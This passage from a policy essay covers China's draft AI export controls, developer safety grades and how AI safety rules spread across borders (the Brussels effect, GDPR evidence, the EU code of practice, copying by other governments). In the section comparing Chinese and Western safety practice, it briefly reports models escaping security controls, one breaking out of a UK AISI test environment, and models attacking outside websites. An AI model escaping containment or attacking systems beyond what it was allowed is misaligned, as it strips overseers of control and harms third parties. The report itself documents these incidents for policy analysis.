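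It's also unclear how much of the change the draft caused. Bloomberg describes the models as following the ministry's proposal, but Tencent released Hy4 only a few weeks after it, which is little time to rebuild a large model. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it released GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the proposal. American developers had already been restricting their strongest hacking tools for months, so Chinese companies may have been copying them or responding to the same incidents. They might also have known what was coming, because the ministry says it consulted the main companies before publishing the draft.

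Releases can also be late or missing for other reasons. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 missed its expected November release, and that new American limits on renting chips abroad could delay it further. A researcher who counted fewer Chinese releases after October could easily mistake a shortage of chips for caution.

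### Safety, profit and national advantage

Officials and developers give safety as a reason for the controls. The ministry says that criminals or other groups could use AI-written malware against critical infrastructure, and that it wants AI to stay under human control. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), an opinion article in the state-run Global Times, defends the controls on the same grounds. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in Hong Kong that models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, would reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm". These statements are plausible, particularly after a summer in which American models attacked real websites.

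For now, developers also have commercial reasons to limit what they release. A developer that removes hacking ability from a model has a better chance of selling it abroad under the new rules and has less to explain to foreign customers. Keeping the weights private also helps Alibaba charge for access, so its decision would make business sense even if nobody had misused Qwen.

The best evidence of a strategic motive is what the list covers. If the aim were only to prevent misuse, there would be little reason to include memory chip design, methods for connecting more than 10,000 AI chips, or software that translates China's minority languages. ChinaTalk notes that China has recently used the catalogue to list technologies in which it dominates world production, mainly those for rare earths, magnets and batteries. *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns*, a report in The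 Straits Times (2026), quotes a Georgetown University analyst who sees a similar pattern in robotics, with China "systematically identifying and controlling" technologies in which its companies play a key role.

The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the list when they are no longer advanced, according to the full answers published by IT Home (2026), a Chinese technology site. This makes more sense for protecting an advantage than for preventing harm, because an AI tool that can break into a badly defended hospital remains dangerous after better tools exist.

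The motives are hard to separate because Chinese leaders don't treat them as separate. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security". The malware ban looks mainly like a safety measure, and the controls on chip design look mainly like industrial policy. The controls on large models could be either. In the opinion column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets them as a demonstration that Beijing could cut off the supply of open models.

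### How Chinese and Western safety practice compare

China's rules reveal little about how much safety work a developer does beyond the legal minimum. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, tries to measure this in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight developers on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. They used public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire.

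| Developer | Country | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | C |
| xAI | United States | D |
| Z.ai | China | D |
| Meta | United States | D |
| DeepSeek | China | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− |

The three Chinese developers scored well below the three leaders, but about the same as Meta and xAI. On this evidence, some of the rivals with weak safety practices that an American company might worry about are also American. An American safety floor would apply to Meta and xAI, and would probably require more change from them than from Anthropic.

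The index favours companies that publish a lot. Chinese developers send much of their safety documentation to a regulator, where the graders cannot see it, and have less reason to publish voluntary commitments than companies in a country without a federal law. So a low grade may partly reflect how Chinese regulation works. The grades also depend on the judgement of a small panel, and the institute that organises the index wants stricter regulation. The grades predate Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and the reductions in hacking ability, so they can't show whether Chinese developers' safety practices improved in 2026.

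Tests of finished models do not depend on what developers publish, and tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 also pointed to weak safeguards. But well-documented safety policies have not prevented security failures at American developers. Ding and Anderson report that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in summer 2026 in which their models escaped security controls and attacked outside websites. Kimi K3 also broke out of a test environment run by UK AISI, but it did not try to attack other companies' sites.

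Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's group assessed how prepared 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents, or for controlling how developers deploy risky models. The picture is partial, and the group warns against using its sample as a ranking. But the results suggest that Chinese developers are not unusual in facing weak rules on these points, and that most of the countries where their customers live have similar gaps.

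### Whether an export rule can protect users abroad

A government usually sets a safety floor to protect its own people, and any benefit to foreigners is incidental. An export rule applies only when something leaves the country, so its direct effects are abroad. If the malware ban comes into force and Chinese companies obey it, a hospital in Brazil will be a little safer, whether Beijing meant to protect foreigners or to keep a useful weapon to itself.

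Most of the draft would do less for them. Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model with three trillion parameters and nobody has tested whether it can help make a pathogen. The developer can offer it to Brazilians through an app without a licence. It can also publish the weights after an automatic approval, for which the draft does not require a dangerous-capability test. The three tests pick out models that are large or highly ranked, which is only a rough guide to danger. One of the rankings is for safety, so a model could need a licence because it ranked highly on safety.

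The exemption for hosted access is easier to defend, because a company that runs the model on its own servers keeps the control it would lose by publishing the weights and can correct a fault for everyone at once. The safety of hosted access for foreign users therefore depends on how carefully the company monitors it, and the export rules don't require any monitoring.

The draft could also make foreign users less safe. ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to release models above the thresholds before the final catalogue appears, because weights that are already public would fall outside it. A company that hurries has less time for testing, which is the problem a safety floor is meant to solve. Other developers might avoid the licence by designing models just under two trillion parameters.

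Export rules do not slow training inside China, so they give American executives no less reason to fear that a Chinese rival will catch up, even if that rival needs a licence to install its model on a customer's computers in Singapore. The malware ban might make Chinese models less harmful, but the Chinese military and government could go on using the full versions at home. The standards that the economic planner announced in November could matter more to the race between countries if they require tests during development and the authorities enforce them.

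## When companies apply one country's rule worldwide

Like export controls, rules about domestic sales can affect users abroad. This can happen if companies find it easier to sell one compliant product everywhere than to make two. Lawyers call this a de facto Brussels effect because most of the known examples involve EU rules.

The effect appeals to supporters of a safety floor because it needs no treaty and no enforcement abroad. If an American developer makes a model safer for its European customers and sells the same model in Brazil, Brazilians benefit too. But the effect can restrain only developers that want to sell in the strict market. Even those developers have little reason to extend a duty to other countries if they can cheaply confine it to that market.

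### Bradford's five conditions

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the effect in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). She argued there that the EU was the only jurisdiction able to influence the rest of the world on its own across several areas of law, from privacy to the environment. In a later interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), she gave five conditions that any jurisdiction would have to meet:

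1. It has a consumer market so large that global companies cannot afford to stay out.
2. Its regulators have the expertise and powers to make rules work.
3. Its politicians want strict rules.
4. The rules target something that cannot easily move away. Consumers usually stay where they are, but capital can leave.
5. Companies find it better to follow one standard everywhere than to follow a different one in each market.

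Bradford thinks the fifth condition, non-divisibility, best explains why companies extend a rule in some cases and not others. The obstacle to dividing a product can be legal, since two companies cannot merge in one country and remain separate in another. It can be technical, when a company cannot easily separate its services by region, or economic, when two small production lines cost much more than one large one. Some companies could divide their products but prefer not to tell customers elsewhere that Europeans get better treatment.

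A duty that depends on where a model is trained fails the fourth condition, while the EU's duties for general-purpose models meet it because they depend on where the model is sold. It is harder to judge whether the EU meets the second condition for AI, because it has little experience enforcing these duties.

In 2021 Bradford thought the United States had the market and the regulators but lacked the political will. A federal floor as strict as the FRONTIER Act would change that and could influence foreign developers with many American customers, but it would have little effect on developers that sell mainly in Asia.

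### Stay or leave, one version or two

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, turned the fifth condition into a comparison of profits. They wrote while the AI Act was still a proposal. In their account, a multinational company facing a strict new rule decides whether to stay in the market. If it stays, it also decides whether to sell its compliant version everywhere or keep a non-compliant version for other countries. Selling one version is more profitable when

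C ≥ N − D

Here C is the company's profit outside the EU if it sells the compliant version there, N is its profit there if it sells a non-compliant version, and D is the cost of running two versions. C is usually lower than N because some customers prefer the unrestricted product, and because some compliance costs, such as paying people to oversee the system, grow with the number of customers. N is net of the cost of meeting other countries' rules.

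Siegmann and Anderljung leave out the one-off cost of complying with the EU's rule, because a company that stays in Europe pays it whether or not it applies the rule elsewhere. They also assume that a product that complies with EU rules complies everywhere else. If two countries' rules conflict, a company that sells in both has to make two versions, whatever the costs.

Suppose a developer would earn $1,000 million a year outside Europe from an unrestricted model and $970 million from one that meets the European rules. Running both models would cost $50 million. In Europe it would earn $200 million before paying $40 million to comply. The table gives its total profit, in millions of dollars, for each choice.

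| Situation | Leave Europe | Two versions | One version | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1,000 | 1,110 | 1,130 | One version |
| Running two versions costs 10, not 50 | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,130 | Two versions |
| Compliant version earns 930 abroad, not 970 | 1,000 | 1,110 | 1,090 | Two versions |
| Business outside Europe doubles | 2,000 | 2,110 | 2,100 | Two versions |
| Europe earns 60 before compliance, not 200 | 1,000 | 970 | 990 | Leave |

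A developer that grows quickly in America and Asia has more and more reason to sell a separate version there. When its business outside Europe doubles, the profit it loses by selling the compliant version there also doubles, from $30 million to $60 million, while running two versions still costs $50 million.

In the last row, one version is still better than two under the inequality, since 970 is more than 950. But staying in Europe with one version would cost $40 million in compliance and $30 million in lost profit elsewhere, and Europe brings in only $60 million. So the decision to stay depends partly on how compliance would affect sales in the rest of the world.

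Competitors also affect the result. Siegmann and Anderljung expect customers outside the EU to be more sensitive to price and quality, because they can buy from companies that ignore the EU's rules. A cheap Chinese model without the European restrictions would lower C for an American developer and make it more likely to offer two versions. If a few large companies dominate the market and all sell one version worldwide, none of them loses customers to the others. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest this may be why Facebook and Google applied the EU's code on online hate speech worldwide.

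### Which duties are hard to split

The cost of running two versions depends largely on how early in development they have to separate. Siegmann and Anderljung call an early separation "early forking". Tesla, for example, once separated its versions late and cheaply, using a software update to limit its Autopilot driver assistance in Europe while leaving its cars elsewhere unchanged. If a rule limited what a frontier model could learn from, a developer that wanted an unrestricted version for other markets might have to train a second model.

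The table applies this reasoning to the kinds of duty that a safety floor might contain.

| Duty | What confining it to one region would involve | Likely to spread |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training data | Training a second model | Yes |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Little to gain, since the results describe every copy | Yes |
| Security of the model's weights | Protecting some copies less well | Yes |
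| Refusing dangerous requests | Different filters or instructions for each region | Partly |
| Publishing a safety framework | A separate document for that region | Partly |
| Reporting incidents | Reporting only to that region's regulator | Little |
| Labels and chatbot notices | Showing them only to users in that region | Little |
| Limits on features | Switching them off in that region | Little |
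| Waiting before release | Launching later in that region | Little |

Siegmann and Anderljung reached similar conclusions about the Commission's 2021 proposal, which focused on riskier uses of AI, such as hiring, rather than on frontier models. They thought duties on accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and documentation were reasonably likely to spread. Duties on training data might spread too, unless the EU required developers to train on European data, which would force them to make a separate version. They thought the spread of chatbot notices depended on whether customers elsewhere came to see a notice as a sign of honesty.

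Security is the clearest case for applying one country's rule worldwide. A developer that guards its model weights closely in Dublin but carelessly in Ohio has not protected them, because a thief needs only one copy.

The results of testing are also hard to confine to one country. A developer that learns from European tests that its model can help design a pathogen knows this about its American product as well. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that an American court might then expect the company to act on it. They speculate that some companies might respond by keeping their European products and risk teams separate, so that a fault found in one place would not obviously apply in the other.

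However, a test can have different consequences in different regions. If the law requires a developer to finish testing before it releases a model in Europe, the developer can release the model elsewhere first. The results would still be useful to Americans, but they might already have been using the model for two months. Having to wait is what puts a developer behind its rivals, and it is also among the easiest duties to limit to Europe. An EU floor that spread in this way would hardly slow an American company in its home market, so it would do little to end a race there.

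### What happened with privacy law

Most of the evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018. The GDPR doesn't cover an American site with only American visitors, so any change such a site made after that date might be a Brussels effect.

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. They counted the outside domains that each site contacted when its homepage loaded. Sites usually contact these domains to show advertisements or measure traffic, and each contact can pass on data about the visitor. Some of the domains also set cookies, small files that let a company recognise the same device later. The table shows the immediate change when the GDPR took effect, after allowing for existing trends.

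| Website based in | Audience | GDPR applies | Outside domains | Outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Elsewhere | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Websites outside the law changed too, but by much less. They had contacted about 15 outside domains on average, so a fall of 2.2% is roughly one fewer domain for every three websites. The fall was also brief, and by November 2018 these websites were contacting more outside domains than before the law. Their use of cookies returned to its old level by October, then fell again in all four groups around the time that Apple and Firefox released browsers that blocked tracking cookies.

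Even this small effect may not be entirely a Brussels effect. Peukert and colleagues judged each site's audience from its web address, language and traffic rankings, so they probably wrongly counted some sites with European visitors as outside the law. Website owners were also unsure how far the law reached, and some may have complied out of caution. Most of the websites that changed were less popular, and the 599 sites in the sample from the world's top thousand showed no clear change. That is discouraging for AI, where the developers that matter most are large and have lawyers to work out exactly what applies to them.

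The study also had no group of websites that the GDPR could not have influenced. Johnson's (2023) review, *Economic research on privacy regulation*, lists this among the main difficulties in studying the law, along with uneven compliance and enforcement. Peukert and colleagues concluded that Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal, which broke two months earlier, could not entirely explain the drop.

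Frankenreiter (2022), in *Cost-Based California Effects*, tracked changes in the privacy policies of almost 700 webpages and found that most American online services promised more protection to European consumers than to American ones. He concluded that the cost of running two versions may matter less than people assume, at least in privacy law. Supporters of the Brussels effect often cite Google and Facebook, which extended new policies worldwide, but Frankenreiter calls them "outliers, not the norm" in a summary for ProMarket.

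Other findings suggest a larger effect. In a hand-coded comparison of companies' American and European websites, 75% of the companies used the same privacy policy on both. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 Princeton undergraduate thesis by Jeremy Colvin, who found that 58% of popular websites offered Americans the GDPR rights to have their data erased and to take it to another service.

These results can be consistent with Frankenreiter's. Two sites can share one policy that gives extra rights only to Europeans. Colvin's figure does not show how many websites offered these rights before the GDPR, and California had passed its own privacy law in 2018, so some sites may have been preparing for that law. Both rights are also fairly cheap to extend once a company has built the tools for them.

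Business customers also spread the rules. Microsoft requires its suppliers to comply with the GDPR, and Australian software companies with no European customers have had to comply because their multinational clients insisted. AI rules could spread in the same way if a bank that uses one model in 30 countries asked the model's developer for the European documentation in all of them.

The privacy evidence is a reasonable guide to how rules on labels, notices and features would spread, because companies can change these according to a user's location, as websites can with trackers. Testing and security duties would probably spread further than that evidence suggests, because making a second frontier model costs a developer much more than changing trackers for Europeans costs a website.

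### Who signed the EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing it is voluntary, but the code gives companies an accepted way to show that they meet their mandatory duties under the AI Act. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most powerful models.

When the Commission published the list of signatories in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and about 20 smaller organisations had signed the whole code. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign. No Chinese developer was on the list.

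xAI objected publicly to the copyright rules. These affect what a company may use for training, so a developer with one main model would have to follow them for all its customers. This may be why they met more resistance than a labelling rule would, since a company has more reason to fight a duty that it cannot leave behind in Europe.

The signatures are weak evidence of a Brussels effect, because the Act already bound these companies in Europe. The effect would consist of what they then did for customers elsewhere. A Thomson Reuters Foundation survey of 2,973 companies worldwide has the same problem. Hajdari reports that 47% of the companies citing the AI Act in their disclosures were based outside the EU, and describes them as having no legal obligation to follow it. But many sell in Europe, where the Act may well bind them.

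The 47% is also a share of a small group. Only 13% of the companies had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those, about 205 companies, cited the Act. Roughly 96 of the 205 were outside the EU, or 3% of the full sample. Citing a law is easier than changing a product, and only 12.4% of all the companies required a person to review individual AI decisions.

### Safety work that came before the law

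The largest developers were already doing some of what the EU now requires. Anthropic published its first framework for managing catastrophic risks in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, so they cannot be the direct reason for these frameworks or the Seoul promise.

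Companies might have been anticipating the law, since drafts from 2022 onwards included duties for general-purpose systems. They also had other reasons to make safety commitments, such as their own concerns about the technology and pressure from governments at the Seoul summit. American developers' published policies contained many more safety commitments in 2026 than in 2022, but EU law doesn't account for all of the increase.

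These frameworks generally cover a developer's models wherever it sells them. Documents that companies write for regulators can be narrower. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with California's SB 53 and kept its older policy as a voluntary one. The same tests can support both documents, so having two does not necessarily mean doing separate safety work for each.

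A law can also matter by stopping a company from dropping a practice it already follows. SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Comparing a company's practice before and after the law would show no change, even if the company would otherwise have cut its testing to keep up with a rival.

The best evidence that a rule had spread would be a practice that a company adopted only after the rule took effect, did not need for any other market, and applied everywhere. The available evidence on frontier developers includes no clear case. Such cases would be easiest to identify among duties that companies had resisted, such as the copyright rules, because companies are less likely to have adopted those practices voluntarily.

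### Products that Europe got late or not at all

Developers have repeatedly treated release dates and features as regional. The table gives three examples.

| Product | Released elsewhere | Released in the EU | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that interpret images | September 2024 | Licence excluded EU residents and companies | Data protection |
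| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition |

The Digital Markets Act's special duties covered Apple's iPhone and iPad software but not its Mac software, and Apple offered Apple Intelligence to European Mac users months before European iPhone users. The inequality predicts this kind of split when running two versions costs almost nothing.

Meta refused to license Europeans the same weights it gave Americans, but nothing in the files stopped a European from running a copy. Open-weight models are therefore an extreme case, because a developer can exclude a region in its licence but cannot give one region a safer version and prevent people there from downloading the other.

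None of these disputes was about safety testing, so the delays are not effects of the EU's safety floor. They show only that companies will delay or withhold products when a rule is inconvenient. But a company that can hold back a chatbot for four months over privacy can do the same over safety tests, while launching on schedule elsewhere.

### How the 2022 forecast has fared

Siegmann and Anderljung called their conclusions tentative. They thought a de facto effect was particularly likely for some systems the AI Act calls high-risk, such as AI in medical devices. High-risk systems made up an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market. Nobody can check the forecast for these systems yet, because the EU has postponed the duties for them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

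They were less sure about large general-purpose models, then called foundation models. They thought an effect was likely for some of them, depending on whether the final Act covered them and whether compliance required changes early in development. The final Act covered them, and most of the leading American developers signed the code. But much of the code's safety chapter describes work these companies had already begun, so it is unclear how much they had to change.

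Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, is more doubtful that AI regulation will follow the pattern of the GDPR. Crum notes that privacy law built on well-established rules, whereas nobody is sure what all the risks of AI are or how best to regulate them. The AI market might also turn out less concentrated than the market for internet platforms, which would make it harder for a few companies to set a worldwide standard. Crum expects governments to borrow from each other, with the EU's approach as one of several. In August 2025 Crum thought it was too early to test this empirically, and there is still little evidence.

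However, one of Crum's arguments could favour the Brussels effect. Companies cannot easily convince customers that their AI systems are trustworthy, so a strict regulator's approval may help them sell. This would raise C in the inequality, perhaps above N, in which case a company would choose one version even if running two were free.

Siegmann and Anderljung also doubted that the effect would reach China. They reasoned that the dominant Chinese technology companies mostly did not operate abroad, and that those that did tended to have separate products already, as ByteDance did with TikTok. The first reason is weaker now, because people all over the world use Chinese open-weight models. Later evidence fits their conclusion better. No Chinese developer had signed the code by August 2025, and the Chinese models that government testers examined in 2026 had weaker safeguards than American ones.

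A developer that gives its model weights away earns little from European users, so it has little to lose by leaving Europe or ignoring its rules. Chinese developers also have to adapt their chatbots to political rules at home, so many already maintain one version for China and another for everyone else. Because they have already done some of the work of running separate versions, adding one for Europe would be a smaller step for them than for a company with only one version.

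Siegmann and Anderljung allowed that influence could also run the other way, with Chinese companies carrying Chinese rules abroad in the products they export. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' hacking ability in late 2026, which could be an early example because a change to a model's weights is exported with the model. But the companies may have had other reasons, and Beijing had not yet made its proposal law.

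## When other governments copy a rule

Governments can also write a foreign rule into their own law. Lawyers call this a de jure Brussels effect when the rule comes from the EU. A copied rule can bind developers that would never follow the original voluntarily. A Chinese developer with no European customers can ignore the AI Act, but if it sells in Brazil, a Brazilian law modeled on the Act could cover those sales.

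### Four channels

Siegmann and Anderljung describe four channels through which EU rules reach other countries' law. The simplest is the blueprint, when governments copy a rule because they expect it to serve their own goals. China's 2021 personal information law, for example, gave citizens protections much like the GDPR's against companies, but none against the state. Greenleaf writes in *EU AI Act* that Chilean legislators have emulated the AI Act, although their bill has not become law.

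A rule can also spread through international agreements and technical standards. In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published guidelines for trustworthy AI. Many of the same concepts appeared in the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The principles impose no duties, though 42 countries signed them. Detailed technical standards would matter more for a safety floor, and the EU has long been influential in the bodies that write them. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the EU might have less influence over AI standards, because the United States and China increasingly treat them as a matter of national security.

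Companies that already follow a strict rule may lobby for it elsewhere, so that their competitors bear the same cost. Siegmann and Anderljung found only one clear case involving an EU rule. European companies subject to an EU environmental management scheme promoted it alongside the green movement, and the international standard ISO 14001 copied it in 1996. There are similar signs in technology. After the GDPR took effect, the heads of Apple, Microsoft and Google's parent company called for an American privacy law like it, though it is unclear how hard their companies lobbied for one. OpenAI similarly hopes that state AI laws will become a national baseline.

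The EU can also make copying its rules a condition of easier trade. It lets companies send personal data freely to countries whose protections the Commission judges adequate, and Japan received this status after strengthening its privacy law. The AI Act has no comparable scheme for general-purpose models, so a government cannot get easier access for its developers by copying the frontier duties.

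### Copying or coincidence

Two governments can pass similar laws without one copying the other, since both may be responding to the same problem. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest checking which law came first and then tracing how it could have influenced the later one. Dates alone can mislead, because a law can influence others while it is still a draft. In January 2022 China proposed that providers tell people when content was AI-generated. California had passed a law on disclosing bots in 2018, and the European Commission had proposed similar duties in 2021. Siegmann and Anderljung found no evidence on whether the Californian law inspired the Chinese proposal, and regulators worried about deepfakes could easily have thought of the requirement themselves.

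General resemblance is also weak evidence of copying because governments can arrive at similar policies independently. According to *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, governments in all the jurisdictions it studied share the same main objectives, including preventing harm, promoting innovation and protecting national security. Similar AI policies can also result from shared administrative problems or from officials' limited vocabulary for describing AI systems, according to *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026).

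Specific details shared between laws are better evidence of copying. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a study of 33 privacy laws outside Europe, 19 of which contained at least seven of ten elements distinctive to the EU's 1995 data protection directive. That many governments are unlikely to have arrived at such similar combinations independently.

### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on AI. It covers 19 countries and territories and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer by the paper's definition. France meets this criterion because its leading company, Mistral, has not trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to outside estimates.

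Five researchers searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026. They looked for provisions in four areas:

- assessing systemic risks
- evaluating models or verifying claims about them
- prohibiting uses or capabilities, and detecting breaches
- reporting serious incidents.

A text counted only if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, or responded to risks specific to such models. The researchers also recorded where a completed search found nothing. Language models helped extract 471 of the 587 records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

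The search found 382 provisions in 101 documents, but only 85 provisions (22%) were in binding law. The EU had 26 of these and Brazil had 18. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own. The table shows what some jurisdictions ask of the companies that build the most capable models.

| Jurisdiction | What it asks of developers | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Assess systemic risks, test models, report serious incidents | Binding |
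| South Korea | Assess and manage risks | Binding |
| Brazil | Assess risks, test models, report serious incidents | Bill dating from 2023 |
| Chile, Kenya, Nigeria | Assess risks and test models | Bills not passed |
| Britain, Canada, Japan | Let government bodies test models | By agreement |
| Singapore, India | Use published testing methods | Voluntary |

Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample had a binding rule in force that required model developers to report serious incidents. Eleven jurisdictions had a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office could act on what it found. Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 concerned how people use AI and only 24 concerned what a model can do. One covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covered offensive hacking.

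These counts exclude American and Chinese law, including California's SB 53, as well as defence and national security rules, court decisions and most voluntary commitments by companies. Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from the AI Act, so the EU was bound to score well, as they acknowledge. They chose the sample deliberately, and it does not represent the rest of the world.

A rule can also matter more than its legal form suggests. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and a bank in the United Arab Emirates could lose its licence for ignoring the central bank's guidance on AI. But neither example shows that a frontier developer abroad would obey.

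### South Korea, Brazil and others

South Korea's AI Basic Act comes closer to the EU's frontier duties than any other law outside the EU, but it sets a higher threshold. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can try to rebut this. South Korea requires a model to pass 10^26 operations, be state of the art, and meet a test of how serious its risks are. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore be presumed to fall under the EU's heavier duties but would not fall under South Korea's.

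This difference matters for foreign rivals because the largest Chinese model released by October 2026, trained with about 2 × 10^25 operations, is above the EU's threshold but below South Korea's. South Korea's threshold of 10^26 also appears in California's law and in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which suggests American influence as much as European. But several governments might have picked 10^26 anyway because it is a round number.

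The duties also differ in content. South Korea's Act does not name weapons or loss of control among the risks that developers must assess, while the EU's code of practice names both. The Act also creates no channel for reporting serious incidents, though officials were consulting on a notice that might add one for the largest models. The study's abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but its detailed findings list Article 30 of the South Korean Act as such a duty.

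Brazil's bill would go further than South Korea's Act because it also covers incident reporting. European influence is also easier to trace in Brazil, because the rapporteur of an earlier bill in the lower house called the EU's efforts the main inspiration for its changes. Brazil's existing binding rules cover other matters, such as AI in the courts and synthetic material in election campaigns.

Vietnam, which the study did not cover, passed a general AI law in December 2025. The law sorts AI systems by risk and puts the heaviest duties on high-risk ones, so it is closer to the EU's rules for uses such as hiring than to the EU's rules for frontier models. Elsewhere, governments often have only principles in common. South Africa had not got even that far, having withdrawn its draft AI policy in April 2026.

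### Copying among American states

Copying is clearer among the American states, because the wording of their laws converged. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's governor signed SB 53, but SB 53 became law first. In March 2026, New York rewrote its act to match California's more closely.

New York dropped its planned spending test and its clause on distilled models when it copied another government's rule, while Illinois added annual audits to the rule it copied. Copying a rule can therefore lower or raise a safety floor, depending on what the borrower had planned and what it adds.

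California's law covers frontier models, as the EU's does, but it is not a copy. Schwab and colleagues cite research showing that the California law's central terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", have no direct counterparts in the AI Act. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung thought that EU-style rules would most plausibly reach US federal law through the states, with companies then lobbying for one national standard. States did act first, and some companies now want a national standard, but they want it modeled mostly on California's law.

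New York and Illinois probably add few developers to those California already covers, since the large ones sell in all three states. But they add duties and another set of officials to enforce them. Because these duties also fall on American companies that fear each other, copying by a state helps more against the race at home than copying by a country whose developers are far from the frontier.

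### Delays in Brussels and pressure from Washington

The EU has made parts of its AI Act less attractive for other governments to copy. Its Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, delayed the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months for uses such as hiring and by a year for AI built into regulated products.

Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish learning, when a government copies a rule that has proved successful, from imitation, when it copies a rule before anyone knows the results. The delays mean that nobody can learn much from the high-risk duties before 2028. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, published by the think tank Carnegie Europe, had already warned that the EU's turn towards deregulation could erode its credibility in setting norms.

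Chile shows how copying another government's rule can fail, though the delays may have had little to do with that failure. An expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed said the Chilean government's revised text followed the AI Act closely. Academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed the text at public hearings, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

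The Omnibus kept the EU's main duties for frontier developers but removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity, so the detailed safety code binds only the companies that signed it. A government that copied the Act's article on testing powerful models would get a short list of duties and would have to write the details itself or borrow them from a voluntary code.

American trade pressure gives governments another reason to hesitate. Canada withdrew a tax on digital services in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. In November 2025 South Korea promised, as part of a trade deal, that its rules on digital services would not discriminate against American companies. Neither case concerned frontier safety. South Korea's AI Basic Act still took effect two months after that promise, although the government said it would not impose fines for at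 least a year.

ITIF sets out the American complaint, listing Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom as having proposed or enacted digital rules similar to the EU's. It also points out that American companies have paid 83% of all GDPR fines while supplying only 10% of the EU's imports of information and communications services. This doesn't prove discrimination, because fines depend on how companies handle personal data, which import figures don't measure. But a similar complaint about frontier duties would be hard to avoid, because most frontier developers are American and even a neutral rule in South Korea or Brazil would fall mainly on American companies.

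Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that countries without frontier developers should focus on how people and companies use AI. He thinks rules that reach foreign technology companies worked when they attracted little political attention, which is no longer the case. Most of the rules in the twenty-jurisdiction study already fit his advice, whether or not their drafters had the US government in mind.

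### Borrowing in pieces

The twenty-jurisdiction study fits what Crum calls experimentalist governance, a theory developed by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. In this theory, governments share broad goals but do not know which rules will work. Each tries its own approach, watches the others' results and borrows what seems useful. Rules may converge over time, but no single government sets them.

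Crum argues that the AI Act is a poor candidate for copying whole. Much of it sets out procedures and leaves the standards for later, and it regulates high-risk uses and general-purpose models in quite different ways. Legislators improvised the rules for general-purpose models and added them after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Crum expects other governments to find the outright prohibitions easier to borrow, because they are more specific.

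The American states and South Korea fit this account fairly well, since each took some ideas and changed others. The Omnibus fits less well, because an experimentalist government revises a rule after seeing how it works, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties before they had applied to anyone. Learning from other countries also requires results to compare. Schwab and colleagues found that most testing provisions name a kind of test without saying what a model must do to pass, and that no jurisdiction combines incident reports about different developers' models. Governments can still copy each other's wording, but they will have trouble finding out whether it made anyone safer.

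### When the copying country has no frontier developer

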